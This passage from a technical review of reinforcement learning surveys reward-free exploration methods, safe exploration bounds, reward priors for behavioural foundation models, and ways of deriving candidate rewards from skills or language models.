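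In small grids of rooms and corridors, ROVER reached every state with fewer samples than the other methods, and its final policy could then revisit them all with about a tenth as many samples. Pratticò and colleagues also trained agents to steer a ball through a U-shaped maze for 250,000 steps, with nine runs per method. The table gives the percentage of the maze that each final policy covered in 50 trajectories. CIC is a skill method, SMM and MAXENT aim for an even spread of states, and ICM-APT is a version of APT.

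| Final policy | From images | From states |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| ROVER | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| CIC | 20.5 | 82.0 |
| ICM-APT | 65.0 | 65.3 |
| SMM | 25.2 | 60.1 |
| RND | 23.6 | 47.7 |
| MAXENT | 17.5 | 19.9 |

The maze is too easy to show much about ROVER, because random actions already cover three quarters of it, but it does show how poor the other methods' final policies can be. A poor final policy matters most when the agent has to find the reward by reaching it, which is the case ROVER addresses. If someone can relabel the stored data, a method with a poor final policy may still have collected a good dataset. ROVER is also not yet practical for robots, since it handles only a finite set of actions and its matrix operations require a lot of computation.

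### When the trained policies choose where to explore

All these explorers collect data without using the policies that will later learn from it. The forward-backward representation (FB) trains a family of policies, one for each task vector z, so the agent can instead collect data by running one of these policies and then train the whole family on that data. Only one part of FB matters here, a network F such that F(s, a, z) · z estimates the return of taking action a in state s and then following the policy for z, under the reward that z represents.

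Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, train K copies of F and explore with the policy whose return the copies disagree about most:

variance = (1/K) Σₖ ((Fₖ − F̄) · z)²

where F̄ is the average of the copies. Suppose that two copies give (3, 1) and (1, 3), whichever task vector they receive. For z = (1, 1), both estimate a return of 4 and the variance is zero. For z = (1, −1), the estimates are 2 and −2 and the variance is 4, so the agent explores with the second vector. It compares a random sample of task vectors in this way every 100 steps.

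Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested the method on 15 tasks with five simulated bodies, using ten seeds. It needed less data than FB with randomly chosen task vectors and ended with similar or better scores. The advantage was small for the cheetah, which is easier to control. Random task vectors did far better than random actions, probably because a policy from the family does something coherent for many steps. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) also uses the family to explore after training, searching for a reward that the agent can only observe by acting.

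The drawback is a feedback loop. If the policies only shuffle about, the agent collects data on shuffling and trains the next policies on it. Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, saw this happen when they trained FB on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with twelve joints. With random task vectors, the stored data stopped becoming more varied, performance got worse and the robot dragged its feet.

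Their remedy, FB-MEBE, directs the robot towards behaviour that it has achieved only rarely. It has two parts. The first fits a probability density q to the stored states and picks one of them as a goal, with a weight of

(q(s) + 0.1)⁻²

FB then converts the goal into a task vector. A state in a region with density 0.1 gets a weight of 25, and one in a region with density 0.4 gets a weight of 4. If the regions are the same size, the second contains four times as many stored states, so its total weight is 16, against 25 for the first. The robot therefore still aims for the rarer behaviour more often. With uniform sampling, it would aim for the common behaviour four times as often as the rare one. FB-MEBE chooses 80 per cent of its task vectors this way and the rest at random.

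The second part is a regularising critic, which predicts future penalties for sudden joint accelerations, abrupt changes of action and sliding feet. Each policy maximises its FB return plus 20 times the critic's value. When Hu and colleagues added only the critic to FB, it reduced the foot dragging but also the exploration. They suspect exploration fell because a robot that stands still incurs hardly any penalties.

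The comparison covered 17 tasks of moving at a given velocity and 17 of holding a given body orientation, with five seeds. FB-MEBE had the highest average score on the velocity tasks, and its advantage was clearest at high speeds. On the orientation tasks, it matched the best alternative, which samples goals uniformly from the data, but learned more slowly. It was also worse than other methods at small tilts, which the robot visits often anyway.

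Hu and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real Go2 robot without further training. Under joystick control, the robot followed velocity commands, walked forward with its body pitched at 15 degrees, and turned while keeping its body 0.32 metres above the ground. All the exploration had taken place in simulation, and the hardware test demonstrated the policies on one robot without comparing methods.

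FB-MEBE also relies on more human guidance than the word "unsupervised" suggests. It measures rarity only in horizontal velocity for the first set of tasks and only in body orientation for the second, so a designer had already chosen which kind of variety mattered. For velocity, Hu and colleagues also discarded states in which the robot tilted by more than 21.5 degrees. Otherwise the method would learn to fall, because a falling robot moves fast in unusual directions.

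### The risk of damage

A simulated robot can fall a million times at no cost, but a real one can't, and an agent without a reward has nothing to discourage it. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, prove that an agent can explore within a limit on harm, provided that it starts with a policy already known to be safe. A cost function defines the harm, scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1, and the expected total must stay below a threshold τ in every episode. Their algorithm, SWEET, proceeds as follows:

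1. Play the safe policy, estimate the transition probabilities from the data, and compute for every policy an upper limit U on the error in its estimated cost or return.
2. Keep playing the safe policy until its own estimated cost plus U is comfortably below τ.
3. From then on, allow any policy whose estimated cost plus U is at most τ, and play the allowed policy with the largest U.
4. Stop when the largest U among the allowed policies falls below a set level.

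With τ = 0.1, a policy with an estimated cost of 0.05 and U = 0.03 is allowed. A policy with a lower estimated cost of 0.03 but U = 0.09 is not allowed, because its estimate is too uncertain. As the agent collects more data, U shrinks and more policies are allowed.

The title's "nearly no additional" needs a qualification. The bound on the number of trajectories contains a factor 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the safety limit τ and the expected cost of the safest policy, and so cannot exceed τ. If a cost of 1 means a crash, τ = 0.1 permits a crash in one episode out of ten, and the bound is at least 100 times the one without a safety limit. Permitting one crash in a thousand episodes raises the factor to at least a million. A better algorithm might need less data, but this theorem doesn't guarantee that strict safety requires little extra data.

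*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) applies the safety limit at every step, so safe steps can't offset a dangerous one. The agent has to learn the costs from noisy measurements, and the aim is to keep violations small rather than prevent them all. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), an agent called the guide learns to explore safely without a reward in a laboratory or simulator, where accidents are allowed. The guide then protects a second agent while that agent learns the real task.

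The regularising critic in FB-MEBE offers much weaker protection. Its penalties make movement smoother, but they set no limit on harm, and a policy will still incur them if the gain in return is large enough.

### Choosing a signal, a budget and a stopping point

The choice of signal depends mainly on what the agent observes. Disagreement is a sensible default when the environment is partly random. Distance-based signals suit observations made up of a few physical quantities on comparable scales, but are risky with images. Skills are useful in themselves but have a poor record for gathering data. If FB will compute the policies anyway, its uncertainty can guide exploration, at the risk of the feedback loop that Hu and colleagues found. Random actions take almost no effort to try, so they belong in every comparison.

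Longer exploration runs on URLB sometimes produced a worse starting point, and saving the networks at intervals guards against this. Saving all the data matters even more if it will be relabelled later. URLB's replay buffer held only a million transitions, so an agent that explored for 2 million steps using state observations had overwritten the first half of its experience by the end.

SWEET and the algorithm of Kaufmann and colleagues stop when an upper bound on the remaining error is small enough, but neural networks have no reliable bound of this kind. A practical substitute is to set aside a few varied test rewards, compute policies for them from the collected data about every 100,000 steps, and stop exploring when the policies' scores level off. This works only to the extent that the test rewards resemble those used later.

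Several problems show up in the data before anyone trains a policy on a candidate reward:

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The intrinsic reward stays high in one place after many visits | Random events that no model can predict |
| The variety of stored states stops growing early | Narrow policies and narrow data are reinforcing each other |
| The most unusual states are mostly falls or collisions | The signal rewards failure because failure is rare |
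| Recent episodes cover much less than the full dataset | The agent has abandoned places it once explored |
| Coverage is no better than with random actions | The signal adds nothing, or the environment is too easy to need one |

Where expert trajectories exist, they allow a more direct check. If the intrinsic reward along them is still high, the agent is unfamiliar with the states that good behaviour passes through. Rajeswar and colleagues calculated the correlation between this reward and later performance across the URLB tasks. It was −0.60 for latent Bayesian surprise, the signal in their best agent, and −0.54 for ICM, but only −0.03 for RND, for which the check appears to be useless. These figures are rough because there are only twelve tasks.

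## Drawing candidate rewards from a probability distribution

Once the data is stored, someone has to choose which rewards to train on. If the candidates form a short list, a planner can optimise them one at a time. Choosing rewards for a family of policies takes more thought, because all the policies share one network that receives the task vector z as an extra input, and the network learns what z means only from training examples. Di Ventura and colleagues note that nearly every method that can select a policy instantly for a new reward trains on invented rewards. The hope is that a varied enough sample will cover the rewards that turn up later.

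Choosing training rewards therefore means guessing which rewards the agent will face later. An agent trained only on single goals in the ring of twelve states has never had to weigh a small reward nearby against a large one far away, or to avoid a state. Skill discovery and language models can also supply rewards, but the simplest source is a reward prior. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) traces Gaussian reward priors back to work from 1998 and 2000, and points out that nobody has established which distribution over environments is best for pretraining.

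### Maximising an average over unknown rewards

Ollivier's objective makes the bet explicit by averaging returns over the prior, much as researchers average over test tasks:

J = E over r ~ β and s₀ of V(s₀), the value of policy π_z under reward r, with z = Φ(r)

Here β is the reward prior, s₀ is the starting state and Φ is the rule that turns a reward into a task vector z. Training adjusts both Φ and the policies. If z could be as long as the reward, Φ could copy the reward, and the family would contain a separate best policy for each reward. On the ring, z needs only twelve numbers for this. In a continuous environment, a reward can contain infinitely many numbers, while z typically has about 50. Different rewards therefore end up with the same z, and the hard part is choosing which rewards should share one.

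Ollivier describes four priors that assume as little as possible about the task. All four use ρ(s), the share of the stored data in state s. If the agent explored the ring evenly, ρ(s) is 1/12 for every state.

The white-noise prior draws the reward in each state independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The probability density of a whole reward function is

β(r) ∝ exp(−½ Σ ρ(s) r(s)²)

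so r(s) has a variance of 1/ρ(s). On the ring the variance is 12, and rewards are typically about 3.5 above or below zero, with no connection between neighbours. A state with only 1 per cent of the data would have a variance of 100, so the most extreme rewards tend to fall where the data is thinnest.

The Dirichlet prior makes rewards smooth over time, so that states that follow one another in the data tend to have similar rewards:

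β(r) ∝ exp(−½ [E(r(sₜ) − r(sₜ₊₁))² + α Σ ρ(s) r(s)²])

E is the average over stored transitions, and α is a small positive constant. On the ring, one possible reward alternates between +1 and −1 from state to state, and another is +1 in states 0 to 5 and −1 in states 6 to 11. White noise makes them equally likely. The average squared difference between neighbours is 4 for the alternating reward and 0.67 for the other, so the Dirichlet prior makes the smoother one exp(1.67) = 5.3 times as likely.

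The single-goal prior picks a state s* with probability ρ(s*), sets the reward there to 1/ρ(s*) and leaves it at zero everywhere else. On the ring, one random state has a reward of 12. The factor 1/ρ compensates for how rarely some goals are visited. In a continuous space, it also stops the returns from vanishing, because a policy almost never reaches any one exact point.

The scattered-goals prior picks k goals s₁, …, s_k in the same way and gives each a random weight wᵢ, which may be negative:

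r(s) = cₖ Σᵢ wᵢ/ρ(sᵢ) · 1[s = sᵢ]

With goals 3 and 9, weights 1 and −0.5, and cₖ = 1/√2, the reward is 8.5 in state 3 and −4.2 in state 9. If the weights come from a standard normal distribution and cₖ = 1/√k, the reward in each state of the ring has variance 12 for any k. The prior then approaches white noise as k grows.

These priors are easy to mix because J is an average over rewards. The program can pick one prior at random for each training step, as long as it updates values and policies consistently for all of them.

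### Why the best policy does not hedge

Suppose several rewards share one task vector, so the agent cannot tell which of them it faces. Ollivier proves that the best policy for that vector is the one that is optimal for the average of those rewards. This is because a fixed policy's return is linear in the reward, so its average return over the rewards equals its return for the average reward.

This example has two candidate rewards on the ring. Goal 3 has probability 0.6 and goal 9 has probability 0.4, and each gives 1 per visit. The average reward gives 0.6 for entering state 3 and 0.4 for entering state 9. The table compares four policies that start in state 0, with γ = 0.9.

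| Policy | Return for goal 3 | Return for goal 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to state 3, then step on and off it | 4.26 | 0 | 2.56 |
| Go to state 9, then step on and off it | 0 | 4.26 | 1.71 |
| Toss a coin in state 0 to choose between them | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Always move right | 1.13 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

The coin toss guarantees an expected return of 2.13 whichever goal is real, but the first policy scores higher on the objective, even though it earns nothing in 40 per cent of cases. It would still score higher if the odds were 51 to 49. A compromise policy is chosen only when it has the highest average return. If both rewards also gave 0.8 for entering state 0, the best policy would be to keep stepping out of state 0 and back, for a return of 3.79, and the agent would never learn which goal was real.

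Optimising the same average can also produce a policy that does very badly under a rare reward. Suppose that 99 of every 100 rewards that share a task vector give 1 for entering state 3, and the hundredth gives −50. The average is 0.49, which is still positive, so the policy enters state 3, and its return under the hundredth reward is −213.

One possible remedy is to subtract a penalty for the variance of the return across rewards. Under white noise, the variance of a fixed policy's return is proportional to Σ d(s)²/ρ(s), where d(s) is the policy's occupancy of state s. On an evenly explored ring, this is proportional to the sum ROVER minimises to spread its visits. Ollivier sees no obvious way to include the penalty when training successor features, though it is simpler with FB. The no-hedging result also assumes that the agent learns nothing after the policy starts. An agent that observed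 its rewards could try state 3, find nothing and move on to state 9.

### The prior hidden in successor features

Ollivier shows that methods based on successor features imply a white-noise prior on rewards, although they are formulated without one. These methods choose z by least squares so that the weighted sum of features φ(s) · z fits the reward on the stored data, and they train the policy for z on φ(s) · z instead of the original reward. Under white noise, the part of the reward that the features cannot express is independent of z and averages to zero. The average of all rewards that share z is therefore exactly φ(s) · z, which makes it the correct reward to train on. Apart from details of scaling, the same prior also justifies VISR, an older skill-discovery method derived in another way.

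Under a different prior, the method can fail badly. If the ring has a single feature, φ(s) = s − 5.5, least squares turns goal 3 into z = −2.5/11.9 = −0.21 and each other goal into a different z. When all future tasks are single goals, z therefore identifies the task completely, and a policy trained on the goal itself would be perfect. The usual method instead trains on the reward −0.21 × (s − 5.5), which is highest in state 0. Its policy steps back and forth between states 0 and 1 and never enters state 3. Goals 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5 get the same policy because their task vectors are also negative.

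White noise causes a different problem when the program learns the features. Ollivier analyses an agent that can reach any state and stay there, with γ close to 1 and only one feature. The best feature is then zero in all but two states, and the agent goes to whichever of those two has the higher reward. On a ring where the agent could stand still, it would earn an average of about 1.95 per step, compared with 5.64 for an agent that knew all twelve rewards. A goal in any of the other ten states would give z = 0, so the feature would not register it. The Dirichlet prior does not fix this, because it affects only which two states the feature uses. Ollivier suggests mixing dense priors with sparse ones, which need features that register a goal in any state, but says it is unclear how much this helps.

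The choice between broad priors matters less when policies have to stay close to the one that collected the data. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) proves that the same features are best for white noise, single goals and scattered goals when the penalty for departing from the data is strong. The error in this result shrinks with the square of the penalty's strength. The paper gives no algorithm for learning those features, and a policy held so close to the data cannot improve much on the one that collected it.

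### Functional reward encodings

An early test of sampled rewards on large problems came from Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*. Their method, FRE, does not require rewards to be weighted sums of features. It has three stages:

1. Draw a reward function from the prior and calculate its value in 32 random states from the dataset.
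2. Train an encoder to compress these 32 pairs of state and reward into z, and a decoder to predict the reward in eight other states from z. A penalty on the information in z keeps it compact.
3. Freeze the encoder and train a policy that takes z as an input, using new rewards from the prior and an offline algorithm called implicit Q-learning.

Frans and colleagues drew rewards from an equal mixture of three kinds. The first gives −1 for every step until the agent reaches a random goal. The second is a linear function of the state, with most of the weights set to zero. The third is the output of a small neural network with random weights. White noise would be useless here, because knowing the reward in 32 states would not help predict the reward in any other.

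FRE was tested on a four-legged robot in a maze, two simulated runners and a robot hand in a kitchen. It scored 57 out of 100 overall, against 24 for FB and 18 for successor features, and it identified each test task from 32 labelled states, where the other two used 5,120. FB was better at making the runners move at a set speed, scoring 64 to FRE's 34 on the walker and 51 to 20 on the cheetah. These figures do not isolate the effect of the prior, because the methods used different learning algorithms. In the maze, FRE also received a discretised version of the robot's position, which FB did not.

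A second experiment is more informative about priors, because it changed only the training rewards and kept the training budget fixed. These are the scores in the maze:

| Training rewards | Reaching goals | Moving in a direction | Following paths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 66.0 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 26.1 |
| Linear functions | 6.0 | 55.5 | 50.5 | 31.6 |
| Random networks | 24.0 | −6.6 | 65.4 | 25.3 |
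| Goals and linear functions | 54.0 | 67.1 | 55.8 | 46.9 |
| All three | 48.8 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 47.3 |

The overall score includes a fourth test, with rewards from a noise generator, on which every version did poorly. Each narrow prior failed on at least one kind of task unlike its own. But the full mixture did 17 points worse at reaching goals than training on goals alone. Adding random networks to the other two kinds of reward made almost no difference overall.

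Frans and colleagues call their prior "somewhat ad hoc", and they had to adjust it by hand. In the maze, they removed the robot's position from the linear rewards because the position's scale made training unstable.

### Signal dilution

Methods based on FB and successor features usually draw the task vector directly instead of drawing a reward function. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common recipe for FB. It draws half of the vectors uniformly from the surface of a sphere. It computes the other half by passing random stored states through the network that produces FB's features, so that each vector represents the task of reaching one of those states. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) uses the same split. The usual prior over task vectors therefore depends partly on the data.

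Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) argue in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that most uniformly sampled task vectors have little to do with anything the agent can change. Suppose that policies differ only in how fast the robot moves, and that one feature measures speed. A random task vector of length 1 typically puts a weight of about 0.14 on speed when d = 50, and about 0.03 when d = 1,000. The other weights multiply features that are the same for every policy, so all policies earn nearly the same return and the learning algorithm has little basis for telling them apart.

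The general result takes a few lines. Let ψ be the expected discounted sum of features under a policy, so that the policy's return for task z is ψ · z. If Σ is the covariance matrix of ψ across policies, the variance of their returns for one task is zᵀΣz. Now average over all vectors z of length 1. Each squared entry of z averages 1/d, because the d squares add up to 1, and the products of different entries average zero. This leaves

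average variance of returns = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)/d

where the λs are the eigenvalues of Σ, the variances of behaviour along d perpendicular directions. If they add up to 5, the average variance is 0.1 at d = 50 and 0.005 at d = 1,000. In standard deviations, the typical difference between policies falls from 0.32 to 0.07.

The example assumes that the total variance stays bounded as d grows, so that extra features describe the same variety of behaviour in finer detail. Scaling every feature vector to length 1 guarantees this, because ψ then has length at most 1/(1 − γ). The proof by Bendib and colleagues requires only that the eigenvalues tend to zero. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their sum grows without limit, but their average still falls from 0.09 at d = 50 to 0.0075 at d = 1,000. The average does not fall if each new feature adds as much variance as the last.

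The result also depends on the length of the task vectors. The recipe for FB uses vectors of length √d, which multiplies the variance by d and cancels the division by d. But rescaling does not make random tasks as informative as well-chosen ones. If the largest eigenvalue is 2, the variance across policies for a task vector along its eigenvector is 20 times that for an average random vector at d = 50, and 400 times at d = 1,000. A designer may still want a large d, because fewer rewards have to share a policy when task vectors have more dimensions.

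### Taking tasks from stored trajectories

Bendib and colleagues replace the uniform vectors with ones that describe what the agent did while exploring. They first train the features and then keep them fixed. They cut about 10,000 pieces of random length from the stored trajectories, and for each piece compute

z = ψ̃/‖ψ̃‖, where ψ̃ = Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)

This is the vector of length 1 that gives the piece its highest possible return. Finally, they fit a mixture of normal distributions to the 10,000 vectors and draw training tasks from it. About 20 components are enough.

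In the ring example, the features are a state's horizontal and vertical position, with state 3 at the top. A piece that passes through states 2, 3 and 4 has ψ̃ = (0.10, 2.47) with γ = 0.9. This gives z = (0.04, 1.00), which rewards being high up. The best policy for this task steps on and off state 3 forever, which the stored piece did not do. Because the data is used only to choose the task, the agent can learn to perform it better than the stored piece did.

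Bendib and colleagues ran experiments on a simulated cheetah, walker and quadruped, with four test tasks each, such as running, flipping and jumping. For each robot, they used 10 million transitions collected with RND. They tested several ways of learning features, with d = 50 and five seeds, and for each one changed only how they drew the task vectors. Drawing vectors from the data did better than drawing them uniformly in 13 of 15 comparisons and about equally well in the other two, with an average gain of 20 per cent. The gain over the half-and-half recipe for FB could be smaller, because the baseline here drew all its vectors uniformly.

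A further comparison shows which parts of the method matter. The scores are average returns on each robot's tasks.

| Source of task vectors | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole trajectories | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Pieces of trajectories | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Mixture fitted to the pieces | 579 | 611 | 704 |

Whole trajectories work badly because they blend several behaviours, and a quadruped that falls early spends most of the episode on the ground. Fitting a mixture helps, and Bendib and colleagues attribute this to the new tasks it generates between the observed ones. The quadruped results are uncertain, with a standard deviation of 124 for uniform sampling.

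The two sampling methods differed most when d was increased from 50 to 1,000. With uniform sampling, scores often dropped quickly beyond d = 100, and the method almost stopped working on the cheetah and walker at d = 750 and 1,000. Scores stayed fairly stable with vectors from the data. This fits the dilution formula, as does a separate measurement on stored trajectories, in which the average variance fell rapidly as d grew.

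### Broad priors against data-derived ones

The argument for a broad prior, such as uniform sampling over all directions, is that nobody knows the future tasks and past behaviour may be a poor guide to them. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that their method under-represents behaviour that is possible but rare in the data. If the cheetah flipped over backwards in only a few of 10,000 pieces, the fitted mixture will rarely produce flipping as a task. The method also builds each task from states the agent visited, so it may seldom produce a task of avoiding common states, whose vector is roughly opposite to the one for reaching them.

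The other side can reply that a broad prior helps only if the data supports the behaviour. Offline training cannot teach a flip if no stored transition resembles one, however often the prior produces rewards for flipping. The disagreement is therefore about behaviour that is present but rare in the data. For common behaviour, Bendib and colleagues have the better evidence. When they blended uniform vectors into their mixture, scores fell as the uniform share rose, though less clearly for the quadruped.

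Those tests favour data-derived vectors, however, because walking, running and jumping are things an exploring robot does anyway. Bendib and colleagues note that common benchmark tasks suit their method, and the maze results of Frans and colleagues show how strongly a match between candidate rewards and test tasks can affect scores. No experiment here tested data-derived vectors on tasks chosen for being rare in the data, where a broad prior should have an advantage.

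Uniform vectors can also be useful at moderate d. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) report in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* that random task vectors with d = 50 selected varied and efficient behaviours from a trained family. This result concerns choosing policies after training, so it does not settle which vectors to train on, but it suggests that the case against uniform sampling is much stronger at d = 1,000 than at d = 50.

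A sensible default is to draw most tasks from the data, especially when d is in the hundreds, and to add any rewards that the designer already expects. Frans and colleagues added such rewards, using random functions that depend only on position or only on velocity, without changing the algorithm. To cover rare behaviour, one could give unusual trajectory segments more weight before fitting the mixture, much as FB-MEBE does with its goals.

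A mismatched prior causes no error, because the family returns a policy for any z. Di Ventura and colleagues explain that, for FB and similar families, the mismatch appears as a poorer fit on rewards far from the training rewards. Testing a few handwritten rewards can reveal the problem early. Signal dilution is likely if, with all rewards on the same scale, the returns of stored trajectories vary far more under the handwritten rewards than under the training tasks. If the fitted mixture gives a handwritten reward's task vector a very low probability, the family has had little training on that task.

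## Deriving candidate rewards from behaviour or from language

Randomly sampled rewards cover a wide range sparsely. A designer who wants particular candidates can derive them from an agent's learned behaviour or have a language model write them from a description. Both methods need a criterion for choosing candidates, and that criterion affects which tasks the agent is prepared for.

### Turning skills into rewards

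DIAYN has a poor record as a way of gathering data, but the rewards from its discriminator can serve as candidates. The reward for skill w is log q(w | s) plus a constant. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) sets the constant to −log p(w), where p(w) is the probability of drawing that skill at the start of an episode. The reward keeps changing while the discriminator learns, but once training stops, it is a fixed function of the state and can be used to relabel stored data.

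Suppose three skills divide the ring into states 0–3, 4–7 and 8–11. In each state, the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. The first skill's reward is then log(0.98 × 3) = 1.08 in states 0–3 and log(0.01 × 3) = −3.51 everywhere else, so it rewards staying in that third of the ring. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that an even division like this is optimal on a simple grid, ignoring the bonus they add for acting at random. That bonus pushes skills apart, because a skill that moves randomly near a border will stray into its neighbour's states.

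They also keep p(w) equal for all skills. An older method, VIC, learned p(w) instead. It sampled its most distinctive skills more and more often, and soon trained only a handful.

The discriminator therefore determines whether a candidate is worth having, and it also detects duplicates. If two skills visit the same states equally often, it can at best give each a probability of one half, which lowers the reward of both by log 2 = 0.69 per step. When a skill's average reward is near zero, the discriminator recognises it no better than chance. But a high reward doesn't mean the skill is useful. A simulated half-cheetah learned skills that included running in both directions, flipping and falling over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but never in a straight line.

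A new task may also fall between two skills and match neither. VISR deals with this by restricting the form of the discriminator. Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, replace the skill number with a task vector z and require

log q(z | s) = φ(s) · z + constant

where φ(s) and z both have length 1. Learning to recognise skills now also means learning the features φ, and every skill's reward is a weighted sum of those features. The wanted reward no longer has to match a skill that the agent practised, as long as some weighted sum comes close to it.

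Hansen and colleagues tested VISR on 57 Atari games. The agent played for 250 million steps without a reward and then for 100,000 steps with the game's score, from which they fitted z by regression. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human 100, the mean was 109 but the median was only 9, so a few games account for most of the success. The mean fell to 40 with random features in place of learned ones, and to 64 when they replaced regression with trying up to 50 random task vectors and keeping the best. An Atari version of DIAYN with 50 skills had a median below random play. VISR's main weakness, according to *APS* (2021), is inefficient exploration.

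### A chain of reward networks

DIAYN needs a fixed number of skills from the start. Meier and Mujika (2022), in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, create rewards one after another, with no set end. Each reward is a small neural network R that turns an observation into a number. The loop has five stages:

1. Train a policy on the current network's reward.
2. Run the policy, ideally until it reaches rewarded states, and store the states it visits as negative examples.
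3. Carry on with random actions for a fixed number of steps, and store those states as positive examples.
4. Retrain the network to output a on the positive examples and −a on the negative ones, including negative examples from all earlier rounds.
5. Count any output below zero as zero, and return to the first stage.

The fourth stage is what makes each reward differ from the previous ones. Let a state's share be p among the positive examples, n among the latest negative examples and m among all the negative examples so far. The training loss gives the three sets equal weight, so a network flexible enough to fit every state separately would learn

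R(s) = a · (p − n − m)/(p + n + m)

With p = 0.10, n = 0.04 and m = 0.02, the reward is 0.25a. If n and m double, the output is slightly negative and the reward is zero. A state is therefore rewarding only if random steps from the end of the last skill reach it clearly more often than the trained policies do. This excludes duplicates, but a candidate's worth is judged only by whether it lies just beyond what the agent can already do.

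Later rewards are too hard to learn from scratch, so each new policy starts with its predecessor's value network and learned features, and the previous policy controls the first part of many practice episodes. Meier and Mujika tested the loop in a maze where random actions would take about 7 × 10²⁷ episodes to reach the far corner. The chain of policies reached it after roughly 40 rewards. In a separate test on those 40 rewards, removing any one of the three aids made learning fail after an average of 19 to 29 rewards.

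They then trained 50 skills for each of three simulated robots and picked the best skill using the environment's own reward, which was mainly for running forwards. The last column below shows their training steps per skill multiplied by 50.

| Robot | Score of best skill | Steps for ordinary training to match it | Steps to train 50 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 1,094 | 340,000 | 500 million |
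| Ant | 2,506 | 1.2 million | 500 million |
| Humanoid | 9,092 | 55 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid result is impressive for an agent that never trained on the task, but the method is efficient only if its training is reused for many tasks. Exploration with Disagreement could also produce such a result without the chain. Meier and Mujika saved policies at intervals during this exploration and treated them as skills. The best of these scored 10,107 on the humanoid but −170 on the ant.

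In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent worked from images and, after a few hundred rewards, could collect a key, open a door, avoid enemies and reach a fourth room. But the first thing it learned was to lose all its lives, because random play loses lives quickly and every positive example after that showed a life counter at zero. Meier and Mujika solved this by cropping out the counter. They also skipped positive examples that earned almost no reward, and gave the agent more guided practice when its average reward stayed low.

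Because each reward builds on only the latest skill, the agent explored just one of the first room's two exits. In another test maze, it entered an area it couldn't leave and made no further progress. Meier and Mujika suggest extending the chain from several skills at once.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models usually write reward functions for a task that someone has already chosen, but these functions can also label stored data, so they can serve as candidate rewards. The best-known system is Eureka, from 2023. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes how it works. The language model reads the environment's source code and writes a batch of reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each one in simulation and ranks the policies by a score that a person defined in advance. The model then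 receives the scores and a summary of the training runs, and revises the best candidates.

Cardenoso and Caarls's own system, LEARN-Opt, needs neither the source code nor the human score. It works from a written description of the robot and the goal, and produces eight reward functions in each of five rounds of revision. To rank them, the language model first writes three judges, which decide by majority vote. Each judge has one program that computes a measure of success from recorded trajectories and another that ranks the candidates by it. Cardenoso and Caarls checked the votes against their own measures on 150 sets of stored results. Three judges agreed with the human choice more often than one did, and using more than three made little difference. Giving each judge additional measures made it less accurate.

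They ran the whole process ten times on each of five tasks. The table shows scores for two of the tasks, from random seeds the search had not used.

| Reward | Ant: forward speed | Robot arm: share of time with drawer open |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 7.04 | 0.36 |
| LEARN-Opt, best of ten runs | 8.07 | 0.52 |
| LEARN-Opt, average run | 5.30 | 0.15 |
| LEARN-Opt with a human score, average run | 7.01 | 0.16 |

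The best run beats the hand-made reward, but the average run does worse, as did Eureka's average run on these two tasks. Cardenoso and Caarls recommend repeating the search and keeping the best result. But they used a human-defined score to pick the best of their ten runs, and someone relying on LEARN-Opt's judges wouldn't have that score.

The last row shows the effect of adding a human score to the loop. For the ant, it raised the average almost to the hand-made level and cut the standard deviation from 2.50 to 0.41, so the judges had been choosing badly. For the drawer, it hardly helped on new seeds, because the rewards had overfitted to the seed used in the search. On that seed, the average run scored 0.36 even without a human score.

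Revision may not always be necessary. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports that a single attempt with causal guidance did about as well as Eureka on six robot-hand tasks, while one without it did worse.

### Ranking candidates without training on them

Training a policy for every candidate is expensive, and impossible if the agent can no longer use the environment. Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, rank reward programs using only stored data and one expert trajectory. They make 10,000 copies of the expert trajectory with small random errors in the observations and actions, and give each candidate reward the score

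S = ½ (share of stored trajectories with return ≤ λ + share of noisy copies with return < λ)

where λ is the expert's return plus a 1 per cent tolerance. If the expert beats 900 of 1,000 stored trajectories and 8,000 of the noisy copies, the score is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. The language model then compares the best and worst candidates and writes improved versions.

An offline algorithm trained on the resulting rewards scored a total of 725 on nine sets of robot data, compared with 692 when trained on the true reward. Performance peaked after one round of revision on these tasks and after two on mazes, then fell. Sun and colleagues suspect that the rewards had started to exploit the ranking. The test also relied indirectly on the true reward, because the "expert" was the stored trajectory with the highest true return.

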